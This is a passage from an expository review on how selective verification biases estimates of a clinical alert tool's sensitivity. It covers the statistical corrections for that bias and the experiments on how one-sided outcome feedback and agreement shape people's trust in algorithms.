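Even when the verified patients are typical, they may include too few missed cases for a reliable estimate. In the example, each missed case that staff find stands for ten. If they had found 3 instead of 4, the corrected sensitivity would be 67%, and if they had found 5, it would be 55%. A random sample of 85 could plausibly contain anywhere from 1 to 8 missed cases, which would give a corrected sensitivity anywhere from 86% down to 43%.

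Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in published research. One study of a self-collected swab for cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. Of its 435 women, 122 had the reference examination, which found no cases that the swab had missed. A single missed case would have lowered the figure to 70%. The estimate was more stable in a study of heart scans with 14,273 patients and 32 known missed cases. Eight more missed cases would have lowered its sensitivity only from 65% to 62%.

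They also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which 10% had the reference test, and repeated it 2,000 times. The corrected AUROC averaged 0.76, close to the true value of 0.75, but individual results ranged from 0.58 to 0.86. A study of only 100 people with full verification would have been about as precise. Precision depended on how many missed cases the verification found, so verifying more people did not necessarily help. When they verified 60% of people but almost nobody with a low test result, the estimates varied as much as before.

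For a hospital, a reassuring result from a small check of unflagged patients is therefore weak evidence. If the check finds no missed cases in 85 patients, the corrected sensitivity is 100%, but a tool that misses 40% of cases would produce that result in about one of every 70 such checks.

### When doctors check the patients they suspect

Doctors usually test the unflagged patients who worry them, not a random sample. Suppose that the 85 verified patients in the example are the ones who looked ill, and that 12 of them have the disease. The correction scales 12 cases in 85 up to 120 in 850, giving a sensitivity of 60/180, or 33%. The uncorrected figure is 60/72, or 83%. The true sensitivity is 60%, so the correction turns a 23-point overestimate into a 27-point underestimate.

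The corrected sensitivity could also still be too high. If the patients who go untested are confused, frail or unable to describe their symptoms, the disease may be more common among them than among those who get tested.

de Groot and colleagues point out that nobody can test the method's key assumption with the data at hand, because the information needed for the test is exactly what the records lack. Statisticians call outcomes "missing at random" when recorded facts, such as the alert and the patient's age, fully account for who lacks a test result. They call them "missing not at random" when the disease itself or an unrecorded sign of it also plays a part. The phrase "at random" is confusing, since doctors may select patients very deliberately and still leave outcomes missing at random, so long as everything that guided them is in the record.

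Researchers can drop the assumption if they are willing to replace it with another. Arifin and Yusof describe a method that asks how many times likelier doctors are to verify an unflagged patient who has the disease than one who does not. In the example they verified 12 of the 40 missed cases and 73 of the 810 healthy patients, a ratio of 3.3. The hospital could not know this, but it could calculate the sensitivity for several possible ratios:

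| Assumed ratio | Estimated missed cases | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection by suspicion) | 120 | 33% |
| 2 | 65 | 48% |
| 3.3 (the true ratio) | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 27 | 69% |

The estimated sensitivity is between 33% and 69%. This range is wide, but it is still useful to a doctor who believes the tool catches 94% of cases. The 12 missed cases already found rule that figure out, because sensitivity could not exceed 83% even if the tool missed no others.

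More elaborate models produce a single estimate, but it depends on their assumptions. For the heart-scan patients, Arifin and Yusof fitted a model in which the disease itself could influence who had angiography. It put sensitivity at 71.2%, compared with 81.9% from the standard correction and 97.5% with no correction. The lowest estimate may not be the best, because it implies that, among patients with a normal scan, doctors performed angiography on about 1% of those with coronary disease and 4% of those without. It is hard to believe that cardiologists would test patients with the disease less often.

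A related problem arises when some patients get a weaker check than others. de Groot and colleagues discuss a study of whether patients who can fully straighten an injured elbow can safely go without an X-ray. Patients who could not straighten the elbow had an X-ray, while those who could were meant to get a telephone call after 7 to 10 days. A call will miss some small fractures, so treating the two checks as equivalent makes the elbow test look better. However, 181 patients who could straighten the elbow had an X-ray anyway. When de Groot and colleagues based the correction on these patients, the negative predictive value fell below the 97% that doctors wanted. But doctors may have ordered those X-rays for the elbows that looked worst, which would make the corrected figure too low.

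### Weighting each patient by the chance of a check

If the records include what guided doctors in choosing whom to verify, a more flexible method called *inverse probability weighting* can use that information. It weights each verified patient by one divided by the chance that such a patient gets verified. If doctors verify one in ten patients in a group, each verified patient from that group counts as ten.

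Suppose that the doctors who found 12 cases in 85 patients were mainly responding to fever, and that nurses had recorded every temperature:

| Unflagged patients | Number | Verified | Cases found | Each verified patient counts as | Estimated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With fever | 84 | 42 | 11 | 2 | 22 |
| Without fever | 766 | 43 | 1 | about 18 | about 18 |
| Total | 850 | 85 | 12 | | about 40 |

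The estimate returns to 40 missed cases and a sensitivity of 60%. The simpler correction gave 120 missed cases because it treated the feverish patients, whom doctors had tested far more often, as typical of everyone.

This correction works only if fever alone determined which patients the doctors followed up. If they were also responding to a patient's grey skin, and nobody recorded it, the weights would be wrong. The estimate also depends heavily on the single case found among patients without fever. The estimated sensitivity would have been 73% if the doctors had not found that case, and 51% if they had found two.

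Every kind of patient must also have some chance of verification, a condition statisticians call positivity or overlap. If doctors never tested unflagged patients without fever, there would be no verified patients in that group to give extra weight to, and the estimate would omit the group's 18 cases.

A common alternative, *multiple imputation*, fills in each missing test result several times with plausible values based on similar patients, then combines the answers. De Groot and colleagues recommend recording as much as possible about why doctors do or do not order the reference test, since the method can use all of it. Other methods, called "doubly robust", combine a model of who has the disease with a model of who gets verified, and give the right answer in large samples if either model is correct. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) extends this approach to hospitals or populations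 where nobody has recorded outcomes yet. It still assumes that recorded facts explain who was selected, so both models can be wrong if the doctors relied on something unrecorded.

### Comparing decision-makers who check more and less

Computer scientists ran into the same difficulty with bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant would have returned for trial only if the judge releases that defendant. Such data have selective labels, meaning the outcome is recorded only for people who received a certain decision. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the central difficulty as having to judge a new system using records that the existing human decisions produced.

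Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a way round this in 2017 that uses disagreement among judges. They start with the judge who releases the most defendants, since that judge's caseload has the fewest unknown outcomes. From the released defendants, they remove those the model scores as riskiest until the share released matches that of a stricter judge. They then compare how often the remaining defendants failed to return with how often the defendants released by the stricter judge did.

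The method's main advantage over weighting is that it works even when the records omit some of what the judges saw. However, it requires judges to receive similar cases, and it cannot evaluate a policy that would release more people than the most lenient judge did, because there are no outcomes for the additional people.

The same idea can help with missed cases. Imagine two doctors who each see 850 similar unflagged patients. One tests 85 and finds 12 cases, and the other tests 425 and finds 32. The tool therefore missed at least 32 cases in the second doctor's group. If it flagged 60 cases in the same population, its sensitivity was at most 60/92, or 65%, however she chose whom to test. Mullainathan and Obermeyer's comparison of high-testing and low-testing shifts similarly relied on chance differences in when patients arrived. If every doctor on a ward trusted a missing alert equally,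 there would be little variation in testing to use.

### Treating agreement among experts as an answer

Some kinds of patients never get tested. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that weighting cannot work for them because it requires every kind of patient to have some chance of being tested (positivity). They propose using the experts' judgment instead. If experts almost always decide that a certain kind of case needs no investigation, the method records the outcome as negative and trains the model on that label.

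They tried this on records from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using the first report about each of 47,305 children. Call workers decided which reports to investigate, and the researchers had outcomes only for those reports. The outcome was whether the authorities later removed the child from home. The researchers first trained a model to predict the workers' decisions. When the predicted chance of an investigation was below 5%, they added the case to the data as one in which the child was not removed.

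On the real data, adding the experts' judgements made no difference to overall accuracy, probably because the model could confidently predict only a few of the decisions not to investigate. The researchers then altered the data so that the workers' confident rejections were always correct. A model trained only on investigated cases then did badly on the rejected ones, and adding the experts' judgements fixed this. The researchers could detect the failure only when they included the rejected cases in the evaluation. The experiment therefore shows that the method works if the experts are right, but someone looking for cases that experts missed cannot assume that they are.

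That assumption is harder to defend once a predictive tool's alerts guide testing. Doctors may then agree that unflagged patients need no test because they have all seen the same low score. Recording those patients as healthy would add the tool's misses to its training data as correct answers. The follow-up paper, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), shows how to estimate agreement when different experts see different kinds of cases, and cautions that learning from agreement is not always desirable. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) raises a similar concern about predicting recovery after cardiac arrest. Researchers in that field often assume that past decisions to withdraw life support were correct, and a model trained on that assumption can reproduce any past mistakes.

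### Using outside knowledge about the disease

A hospital that knew the true number of cases could avoid most of these problems. In the example, if the disease affects 10% of patients, there must be 100 cases among 1,000 people. The tool flagged 60 of those cases, so it missed 40. The hospital can work this out without testing any unflagged patients.

Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, build this idea into a statistical model that estimates risk for both tested and untested patients. The model includes an unrecorded factor, such as how ill a patient looks, that can affect both the disease and the decision to test. Many different estimates would fit the data alone almost equally well, so they add two constraints. The *prevalence constraint* fixes how common the disease is in the whole population. The *expertise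 constraint* assumes that certain patient characteristics affect testing only through the patient's risk. For instance, two women with the same risk of breast cancer should be equally likely to have a mammogram whatever their height.

The researchers applied the model to 54,746 women aged 45 or under in the UK Biobank, a large health research database. About half had a mammogram within ten years, and 3% of those tested had a cancer diagnosis. The researchers used national statistics to set the rate for the whole group at 2%. Without that constraint, the estimated risk of breast cancer first rose and then fell with age, which contradicts decades of evidence. This happened because young women who have mammograms tend to be at unusually high risk, and the unconstrained model was fitted as if they were typical of their age. With the constraint, the estimated risk rose with age.

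The researchers checked the estimates for untested women against outcomes in those who attended a later follow-up visit. Cancer had appeared in 4.1% of the fifth with the highest estimated risk and 1.6% of the fifth with the lowest. This is encouraging, although women who return for follow-up may differ from those who don't. The model ranked individuals only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.63 in both tested and untested women, about the same as for established breast-cancer risk scores.

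This approach requires an accurate outside figure for prevalence. If the hospital in the example believed that 8% of patients had the disease, it would estimate a sensitivity of 75%, and at 12% it would estimate 50%. Prevalence is particularly hard to establish for sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, the broadest definition produced more than twice as many cases as the narrowest, and all the definitions rely on tests or diagnoses that somebody chose to record. A prevalence figure drawn from such records may omit the same hidden cases that the hospital is trying to count.

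### When selective testing turns a prediction upside down

When outcomes are known only for tested patients, a model can predict well among them and still rank untested patients in the wrong order. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to read electrocardiograms (ECGs), using only emergency patients who later had invasive heart tests. Among those patients, the models were reasonably good at predicting who would need a stent or bypass surgery, with AUROCs from 0.74 to 0.77. The researchers then applied the models to 65,854 visits by untested patients and looked for major heart problems or death in the next 30 days. The AUROCs were between 0.38 and 0.48, which is worse than chance and means that patients the models ranked as safer were more likely to come to harm.

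This happens because of how doctors choose patients for the invasive test. They may test a patient because of an alarming ECG alone, but they usually test a patient with a normal ECG only if something else is worrying, such as severe symptoms or a raised troponin level. Tested patients with a normal ECG can therefore have a high chance of disease. A model given only the ECG learns this pattern and applies it to people whose ECG is normal because their heart is healthy.

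Some of the drop in accuracy could come from the different outcomes used for the two groups, since an untested patient may die of something unrelated to a blocked artery. But the choice of condition clearly mattered too, and the proposed mechanism explains why. Models trained in a Chinese hospital to recognise heart attacks, which often show on an ECG, scored between 0.68 and 0.71 on the same untested patients. A model trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, scored 0.31.

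The researchers also tried inverse probability weighting in a simulation. It prevented the reversal when the weights used the true chances of testing, including the effect of information missing from the model, but not when they used only the model's inputs. A hospital that corrects its data using only its tool's inputs may therefore fix very little.

Retraining could make matters worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a loop in which a decision-maker publishes a model, sees outcomes only for people who score above a threshold, and must then learn from those outcomes. In the terms used earlier, v0 is zero, so apparent sensitivity is 100% for any tool that catches at least one case. The Begg and Greenes correction cannot be applied because it would divide by the number of unflagged patients verified, which is zero.

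*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible results when decision-makers know things that the records omit. To get a single number, it must assume that outcomes are missing at random and that every kind of person has some chance of selection. A hospital can make both assumptions true by choosing at random which unflagged patients to verify, because it then knows each patient's chance of selection and doctors' suspicions don't affect that chance.

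## What experiments show about judging accuracy from partial outcomes

Doctors don't do statistical corrections in their heads. A doctor who has heard of 64 cases, 60 of them flagged, might conclude that the tool catches 94% of cases, or she might suspect that there were others she never heard about. Psychologists have studied how people make such judgments since the 1970s. Their early experiments looked at how people judge their own decisions when some of the outcomes are hidden, and later experiments looked at how people judge an algorithm.

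### How a poor judge stays confident

By 1978, research had found that experts and laypeople often judge badly, and that some clinical predictions bore no relation to what later happened. People were nevertheless very confident in their judgment. That year, Einhorn and Hogarth published a mathematical model in *Psychological Review* of how experience could fail to reduce that confidence.

The model concerns someone who judges a series of cases, acts on those that look good enough and later sees how those turned out. A manager who turns down a job applicant, for example, never learns how that person would have done. In their later review, *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981), the two psychologists explain that the manager's successes therefore depend on her skill, the base rate (the share of all applicants who would do well) and the selection ratio (the share she hires).

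Suppose that over several years a hospital manager interviews 1,000 nurses:

| Manager's skill | Applicants who would do well | Hired | Hires who do well | Good applicants turned away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 100 | 20 (20%) | 180 |
| None | 800 | 100 | 80 (80%) | 720 |
| Moderate | 500 | 500 | 333 (67%) | 167 |
| Moderate | 500 | 100 | 84 (84%) | 416 |

Moderate skill here means a correlation of 0.5 between her ratings and the nurses' later performance, with both following a bell curve.

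With 800 good applicants, a manager with no skill could hire at random and still see four out of five hires do well. To discover that her interviews were useless, she would need to know that four out of five of the people she rejected would also have done well. A manager with moderate skill can improve her record from 67% to 84% just by hiring fewer people. She sees that improvement, but not that she now turns away 416 good applicants instead of 167.

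Einhorn and Hogarth's model also includes the effect of the action on the outcome, since training might turn a mediocre recruit into a good nurse. Treatment prompted by an alert can similarly change a patient's outcome.

Memory may add to the problem. *Behavioral Decision Theory* describes experiments by Estes with simulated opinion polls, in which people remembered how many times an outcome had occurred rather than the proportion of times it had occurred. To judge a proportion, people must also consider the times the outcome did not occur, which they tend to neglect. A doctor might likewise remember dozens of alerts that led to a diagnosis without considering the larger number that did not.

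The model only partly fits clinical alerts. The unskilled manager looks good because most applicants are good, whereas most hospital patients don't have sepsis. In the example of 1,000 patients, an alert that fired at random would be right 10% of the time, and the real tool is right only 40% of the time. That record would not make clinicians overconfident in the alerts. But in both settings, information is missing about the cases that nobody acted on.

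The model shows only that confidence could persist under these conditions. Finding out whether people overlook the missing outcomes takes an experiment.

### Kind and wicked learning environments

Hogarth later distinguished between kind and wicked learning environments. In a kind environment, people get prompt, accurate feedback that is representative of the situations they will face. Weather forecasters work in something close to a kind environment, because they find out the next day whether it rained, whatever they predicted. In a wicked environment, the feedback is missing, late or misleading, so people can learn the wrong lesson from experience.

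A ward can be a fairly kind environment for learning how often an alert is right, since tests soon follow most alerts, but a much less kind one for learning how many cases the tool misses. Even a doctor with ten years' experience might not notice that she has much weaker evidence about the misses than about the false alarms.

However, people can still avoid errors in a wicked environment. *Behavioral Decision Theory* uses Einhorn's term "outcome-irrelevant learning structures" for tasks in which good outcomes don't correct poor judgment, or even make it worse. This happens when people don't understand how the task produces the outcomes they see. A doctor who understands that unflagged patients rarely get tests has some of the knowledge she needs to avoid the mistake. In practice, avoiding it also depends on whether people use such knowledge without being prompted.

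### Filling in the missing outcomes

In *Constructivist Coding*, Elwin, Juslin and colleagues (2007) found that learning from selective feedback did not impair performance, contrary to a common concern. They concluded that participants did more than store the outcomes they saw. Participants also seemed to fill in the missing outcomes from their general knowledge of the task, which the researchers called constructivist coding.

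*Effect of Conditional Feedback on Learning* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) describes an experiment in which 64 participants predicted which companies would make a profit. A computer showed them four numbers about each company, such as the size of its staff, and half of the companies were profitable. One group learned the result for every company during 120 training trials. The other group had 240 trials but learned the result only for companies they selected. Both groups then judged 60 more companies without feedback.

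By then, the group trained with full feedback was selecting 52% of the companies, which was about right, while the group trained with selective feedback was selecting only 33%.

An example shows why filling in the gaps would have this effect. Suppose someone selects 50 of 100 companies and finds that 35 are profitable, while 15 of the 50 she rejected are also profitable. If she remembers only the results she saw, she will think that 70% of companies are profitable. If she assumes that all her rejections were correct, she will think that 35% are. The true figure is 50%. Elwin and colleagues' model, in which people treat all their rejections as correct, predicted a selection rate of 34%, almost exactly the participants' actual rate.

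It may seem odd that people could pass over so many profitable companies without doing worse overall. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions, helps to explain it. Suppose that each company makes an impression on the participant, which she can place on a scale. Unprofitable companies average 0 on the scale and profitable ones average 1, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. She selects every company above some threshold:

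| Threshold | Companies selected | Profitable companies missed | Unprofitable companies selected | Decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 31% | 31% | 69% |
| 1.0 | 33% | 50% | 16% | 67% |

These figures are theoretical, not the participants' scores. Moving from the best threshold to a stricter one lowers accuracy by only two percentage points, because the drop in bad selections nearly offsets the extra misses. But the share of profitable companies missed rises from 31% to 50%. A small change in overall accuracy can therefore hide a large increase in misses, which usually matter more than false alarms for a sepsis tool.

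The experiment also somewhat favored selective feedback because participants in that group had twice as many training trials. Their performance therefore does not show that they learned as quickly from each case.

Ghaffarzadegan simulated how the stricter threshold might develop. In the simulation, a person adjusts her threshold only after a mistake she knows about:

new threshold = old threshold + (impression − old threshold) ÷ τ

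Here τ (tau) sets how slowly she changes her mind. She selects a company if her impression of it is above her threshold, and if the company turns out to be unprofitable, she raises the threshold. Rejecting a profitable company should lower the threshold, but she never finds out which rejected companies were profitable. If she assumes that all her rejections were right, the threshold never goes down, and she selects fewer and fewer companies.

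When Ghaffarzadegan varied the simulated person's skill, speed of learning and beliefs about unseen outcomes, many combinations reproduced a selection rate of about a third. In all of those combinations, the person underestimated how often her rejections were wrong. This evidence is limited because the simulation had to match only one summary figure, and because the simulated person never selects a doubtful company to see what happens, as a curious human might.

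### Later experiments, and the effect of a low base rate

*What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?* (2010), which shares authors with the 2007 study, reports three other experiments that support constructivist coding, the same filling-in. Whether participants got feedback depended on their own decision in some conditions and on the outcome itself in others. The second arrangement is closer to what happens when a missed case of sepsis comes to light because the patient becomes very ill.

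*Living and Learning* (2012) describes two experiments in which participants recruited job applicants. Some began with wrong beliefs about which applicants were suitable. They hired few people when the aim was to perform well, and those hires seemed to confirm their beliefs, but they hired more people and corrected their beliefs when the aim was to learn. Participants got no feedback on the applicants they rejected, so they supplied their own "internal feedback" by assuming those applicants had been unsuitable. Those who hired fewer people therefore came to think that suitable applicants were rare.

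A doctor on a busy ward is like the participants who were trying to perform well. She orders tests to help the patient in front of her, and would need a separate reason to test an unflagged patient just to learn about the tool.

Half of the companies in the 2007 experiment were profitable, whereas only a small share of hospital patients have sepsis. In *Learning to Make Selection and Detection Decisions*, Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth (2012) provide the most useful test of whether this difference matters. They gave some participants feedback on every decision and others only after a positive decision, such as hiring an applicant. They also set the share of cases in which a positive decision was correct at 20%, 50% or 80%.

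Participants did best with full feedback, but the difference was small after 300 learning trials. At base rates of 50% and 80%, those who got feedback only after positive decisions made fewer of them than the full-feedback group, as Elwin and colleagues would have expected. At 20%, they took longer but eventually made about as many. Stewart and colleagues describe their results as partial support for constructivist coding.

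The bias in people's decisions disappeared in the 20% condition, which is the closest to medicine. This is evidence against the claim that one-sided feedback always distorts behaviour. One likely reason is that when few cases call for a positive decision, it is safer to assume that a rejected case was rightly rejected. But the finding concerns only how many positive decisions people made. They could have made the right number and still misjudged how many cases they were missing.

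### When no news means no disease

For an unflagged patient, the natural guess is that she was healthy. Suppose that a doctor learns what happened to all 150 flagged patients in the example, 60 of whom had the disease, and hears nothing about the other 850. Her conclusions depend on how she treats those 850:

| What she does about unflagged patients | Patients she thinks have the disease | Missed cases she counts | Sensitivity she infers |
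|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 40% | 0 | 100% |
| Assumes that all were healthy | 6% | 0 | 100% |
| Assumes that 1 in 20 had the disease | about 10% | about 43 | about 59% |
| *True figures* | *10%* | *40* | *60%* |

If a clinician assumes that the patients whose outcomes she never learns were healthy, she gets a much better idea of how common the disease is than if she leaves them out, but no better idea of how many cases the tool misses. Filling in missing outcomes this way, called constructivist coding, can therefore keep people from overestimating how common something is without correcting their error about missed cases.

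The assumption is also hard to correct because it is right for about 95% of unflagged patients, so a doctor who made it every day would seldom regret it. Because she now believes that 6% of patients have the disease instead of 10%, she has even less reason to suspect missed cases.

Filling in missing outcomes can also help if the guesses rest on sound general knowledge. A doctor who had read that about 1 in 20 unflagged patients had the disease could use that figure to estimate the tool's sensitivity almost correctly, without seeing any missed cases. In the company and hiring experiments, people instead relied on their own judgment of each case. A doctor may also assume that a patient was healthy because the tool gave a low score, but she is then using the tool's result as evidence that the same result was correct.

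### Agreement as a stand-in for accuracy

People can also judge an algorithm without seeing any outcomes, by how often it agrees with them. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) tested this in three experiments with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, which pays people for small online jobs.

Participants read 22 facts about two people who had been on a speed date, such as their ages and how attractive one found the other, and predicted whether one of them wanted to see the other again. They then saw an algorithm's prediction and could change their answer. The dates were real, so the researchers knew the right answers.

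In the first experiment, 301 people made 30 predictions each. For the first 20, Lu and Yin chose dates about which people in a pilot study had felt confident and had mostly agreed with one another. The majority had been right about 14 of these dates and wrong about 6. The researchers assigned each participant to one of three algorithms, whose predictions they had set in advance so that all three were right equally often:

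| Algorithm | Agreed with the majority where it was right (14 dates) | Agreed with the majority where it was wrong (6 dates) | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 14 | 6 | 14 of 20 |
| Medium agreement | 11 | 3 | 14 of 20 |
| Low agreement | 8 | 0 | 14 of 20 |

Participants received no feedback on their own accuracy or the algorithm's. All three algorithms made the same predictions for the last 10 dates, which people had found hard to judge, so any difference in how far participants followed those predictions must have come from their earlier experience.

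Participants who had used the high-agreement algorithm followed it more than those who had used the low-agreement one. Lu and Yin measured how often participants switched their answer on dates where their first answer differed from the algorithm's. The gap between the groups was about half a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.49, p = 0.004). It was smaller on a broader measure, how often the final answer matched the algorithm's (d = 0.34, p = 0.037). The high-agreement group also thought their algorithm was more accurate and reliable, and followed it more even when it was wrong.

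Participants therefore put the most trust in an algorithm that repeated all six of the majority's mistakes. The low-agreement algorithm avoided all six but made six others, and it would have been more useful as a second opinion.

Someone who is nearly always right when she feels confident has good reason to doubt an algorithm that often contradicts her in such cases. But judging an algorithm by agreement fails when people are confidently wrong, especially when the algorithm is wrong about the same cases. For example, the team and the tool both missed sepsis in the 80-year-old man with a broken hip. If the doctors took that agreement as a sign that the tool was good, the missed case would have increased their trust in it.

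Agreement between clinicians and the tool could also explain overtrust on a ward. Most unflagged patients look well to the staff, so the staff and the tool agree about most of them. That agreement alone could lead clinicians to trust the absence of an alert, even if they never learned what happened to any flagged patient. A study that found overtrust would have to separate this effect from the effect of one-sided outcome feedback.

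### What changed when people learned the algorithm's accuracy

Lu and Yin's second experiment used the same dates with 466 new participants. This time the algorithm agreed with the majority on either 50% or 80% of the first 20 dates, and its accuracy was also either 50% or 80%, giving four combinations. Participants then learned the algorithm's overall accuracy, but not which predictions had been right.

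Once participants knew an algorithm's accuracy, their earlier agreement with it no longer had a detectable effect on how much they relied on it overall, but its accuracy did. They followed algorithms that were 80% accurate more than those that were 50% accurate, by about a third of a standard deviation or slightly more on the two measures. Among participants who used an 80% algorithm, those who had disagreed with it more often seemed to follow it more, though that difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.166). Lu and Yin suggest that people may have begun to doubt themselves after learning that an algorithm they had disagreed with was highly accurate.

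Agreement still affected what people thought of the algorithm. Those who had agreed more often with an algorithm that was 80% accurate rated it as more competent and more reliable than others did, but they did not follow it more. A survey alone would therefore have misrepresented their behaviour.

The result is encouraging because a single number was enough to replace a poor guide to accuracy. But overall accuracy worked well here partly because both possible answers were common. In the example of 1,000 patients, the tool correctly classifies 870, an accuracy of 87%, while a tool that never flagged anyone would be 90% accurate. A doctor who heard the 87% figure might feel reassured but would learn almost nothing about the 40 missed cases. Other participants in Lu and Yin's research relied on an accuracy figure from just 20 predictions, a small sample even for a balanced task.

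### When people were unsure of their own answers

People are confident about some cases and unsure about others. For their third experiment, Lu and Yin recruited 402 people and gave each 12 dates in the first phase, again without feedback. The algorithm agreed with the majority on 8 dates and disagreed on 4. The researchers varied whether people were likely to feel confident about most of the dates on which they agreed with the algorithm, and about the dates on which they disagreed with it.

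The effect of disagreeing with the algorithm depended on which answers people agreed with it about. When they mostly agreed on dates they felt confident about, disagreeing on other confident answers made them follow the algorithm less. When they mostly agreed on dates they felt unsure about, confident disagreement had no detectable effect on how much they followed it. These participants thought the algorithm was less accurate, but they also thought they were less accurate themselves.

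Lu and Yin infer that people who generally feel unsure of their judgment may not take enough notice when an algorithm contradicts something they are sure about. For example, a newly qualified doctor who has been unsure about most of her patients might see one who clearly looks septic to her, but no alert appears. If she behaved like Lu and Yin's participants, the contradiction would not lower her reliance on the tool.

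This result is less certain than the first two. The design required the four groups to agree with the algorithm equally often, but they did not, so the researchers analysed only the 308 participants who had agreed with it on 8 dates or fewer. Because this excluded people based on their behaviour during the experiment, the remaining groups may have differed in ways that random assignment would normally prevent.

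### A second test, with less effect on reliance

In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) asked a similar question and got a different answer. They tested whether homophily, the tendency to favour people who are like oneself, extends to algorithms that agree with one's own views. They recruited 862 people through Mechanical Turk and kept the 493 who passed strict attention checks.

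Participants read descriptions of real criminal defendants from Pennsylvania and predicted whether each would be arrested again within three years. They then saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise their answer. The first phase had 5 easy cases and 10 hard ones. The researchers used two algorithms that had nearly identical overall accuracy but disagreed about the hard cases. By switching between them, the researchers could make the displayed prediction match the participant's answer on 9, 5 or 1 of the 10 hard cases. In this phase, some participants learned the true outcome after each case and others learned none. Nobody received feedback in the second phase, which had 15 more cases.

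Agreement had little effect on how much people relied on the algorithm in the second phase. Without outcome feedback, participants who had experienced a medium level of agreement switched to its answer somewhat more often than those with a low level, but the evidence for this was weak overall and stronger for difficult cases alone. A high level of agreement did not increase reliance further. Fogliato and colleagues speculate that people who almost always agreed with the algorithm may have found it redundant.

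Agreement made people more confident in their own predictions when they received no outcome feedback. At the end of the first phase, a medium level of agreement raised confidence by 0.38 points on a five-point scale compared with a low level. A high level seemed to add another 0.17 points, although this was less certain. Agreement had no detectable effect on confidence among participants who had seen the outcomes.

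This change in confidence could matter for missed cases even if reliance stays the same. When no alert appears, a doctor who already thinks a patient is well doesn't change her mind, but she may feel surer and be less inclined to order a blood culture she had been considering. An experiment that counts only how often people switch to the algorithm's answer would miss that effect.

Several differences between the experiments could explain why Lu and Yin found a larger effect on reliance. Lu and Yin varied how often the algorithm agreed with people on cases they felt confident about, so a disagreement looked like the algorithm's mistake. Fogliato and colleagues varied agreement on hard cases, where people had more reason to doubt themselves. They also told participants that the algorithm's probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of people given a 70% chance of arrest were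 arrested, so participants may have had less need to judge the algorithm by agreement. They divided 493 people among 18 combinations of agreement, feedback and payment, an average of about 27 in each, so they could easily have missed a small effect.

Outcome feedback had a clearer effect. Among participants with low agreement, final answers in the second phase matched the algorithm's 76% of the time if participants had seen no outcomes in the first phase and 66% of the time if they had seen them all. Seeing the outcomes probably made people more aware of the algorithm's mistakes, since it was right only about two-thirds of the time. This fits the idea that people rely more on an algorithm when they don't see its errors. The result doesn't show that hiding only the misses would have the same effect, because participants saw either every kind of error or none.

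### Hiding outcomes only for unflagged cases

To test the claim about clinical alerts directly, researchers would show two groups the same patients and alerts. One group would learn every outcome, and the other would learn outcomes only for flagged patients. The researchers would then ask both groups how many unflagged patients had the condition. Neither Lu and Yin nor Fogliato and colleagues did this. Stewart and colleagues came closest, but in their experiment the participant's own decision, not an algorithm's, determined which outcomes stayed hidden.

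That difference could make people either less or more likely to overtrust a tool than their own judgment. People may assume their own rejections were right partly because they like to think well of their judgment, and they have no such reason to defend software. But someone who rejects a company has at least looked at it and has some idea how close the decision was. A nurse may never have thought about sepsis in a patient whose score stayed low, so she would have no doubts to remember later.

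The participants also differed from clinicians. Lu and Yin studied online workers and warn against assuming that their results apply to experts making high-stakes decisions. Fogliato and colleagues also studied online workers. The tasks in these experiments involved companies, job applicants, speed dates and defendants, not patients. Doctors know far more about sepsis than most people know about predicting an arrest, so they may fill in missing outcomes more accurately. But their practice at diagnosis may also make them more confident in their own judgment, which would make a tool that shares their mistakes look even better.

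## How clinicians' trust develops, and how a missing alert becomes reassurance

Clinicians who use a predictive tool see its results every day on their own patients. They may come to believe that it rarely misses a case, and they may then check unflagged patients less. The belief and the change in behaviour need separate evidence, because a clinician can have one without the other.

### What clinicians believe about tools they use

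Teleradiologists read scans remotely for hospitals. At one national practice in the United States, they have software that looks for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans of the head. Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, surveyed 65 of these radiologists. Their answers included the following:

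| Statement | Agreed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The tool rarely misses clinically important haemorrhages | 28 | 43.1% |
| The tool correctly identifies most haemorrhages | 21 | 32.3% |
| False alarms are rare enough to be acceptable | 12 | 18.5% |
| I trust the tool when it agrees with my reading | 33 | 50.8% |
| I trust the tool when it conflicts with my first impression | 2 | 3.1% |
| I look less thoroughly than usual at a scan the tool labels negative | 4 | 6.2% |

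One-sided feedback should lead people to think that a tool raises many false alarms but seldom misses a case. Some of these radiologists thought so. Twenty-eight agreed that the tool rarely missed important bleeding, but only 12 agreed that its false alarms were acceptably rare, so at least 16 must have held the first view without the second. They could apparently judge the alerts and the negative results separately.

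They may also have been right. The survey did not compare anyone's answers with the tool's measured sensitivity, so it cannot show overtrust. Radiologists also read every scan themselves, flagged or not, so a haemorrhage the tool misses stays hidden only if the radiologist overlooks it too. In written comments, 22 radiologists complained about false alarms and four mentioned missed haemorrhages, including one who had seen several.

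The answers about agreement suggest that many radiologists, like the online workers in Lu and Yin's experiments, judged the software's accuracy by whether its output matched their own judgments. Software will seldom change a diagnosis if people trust it only when it matches what they already think.

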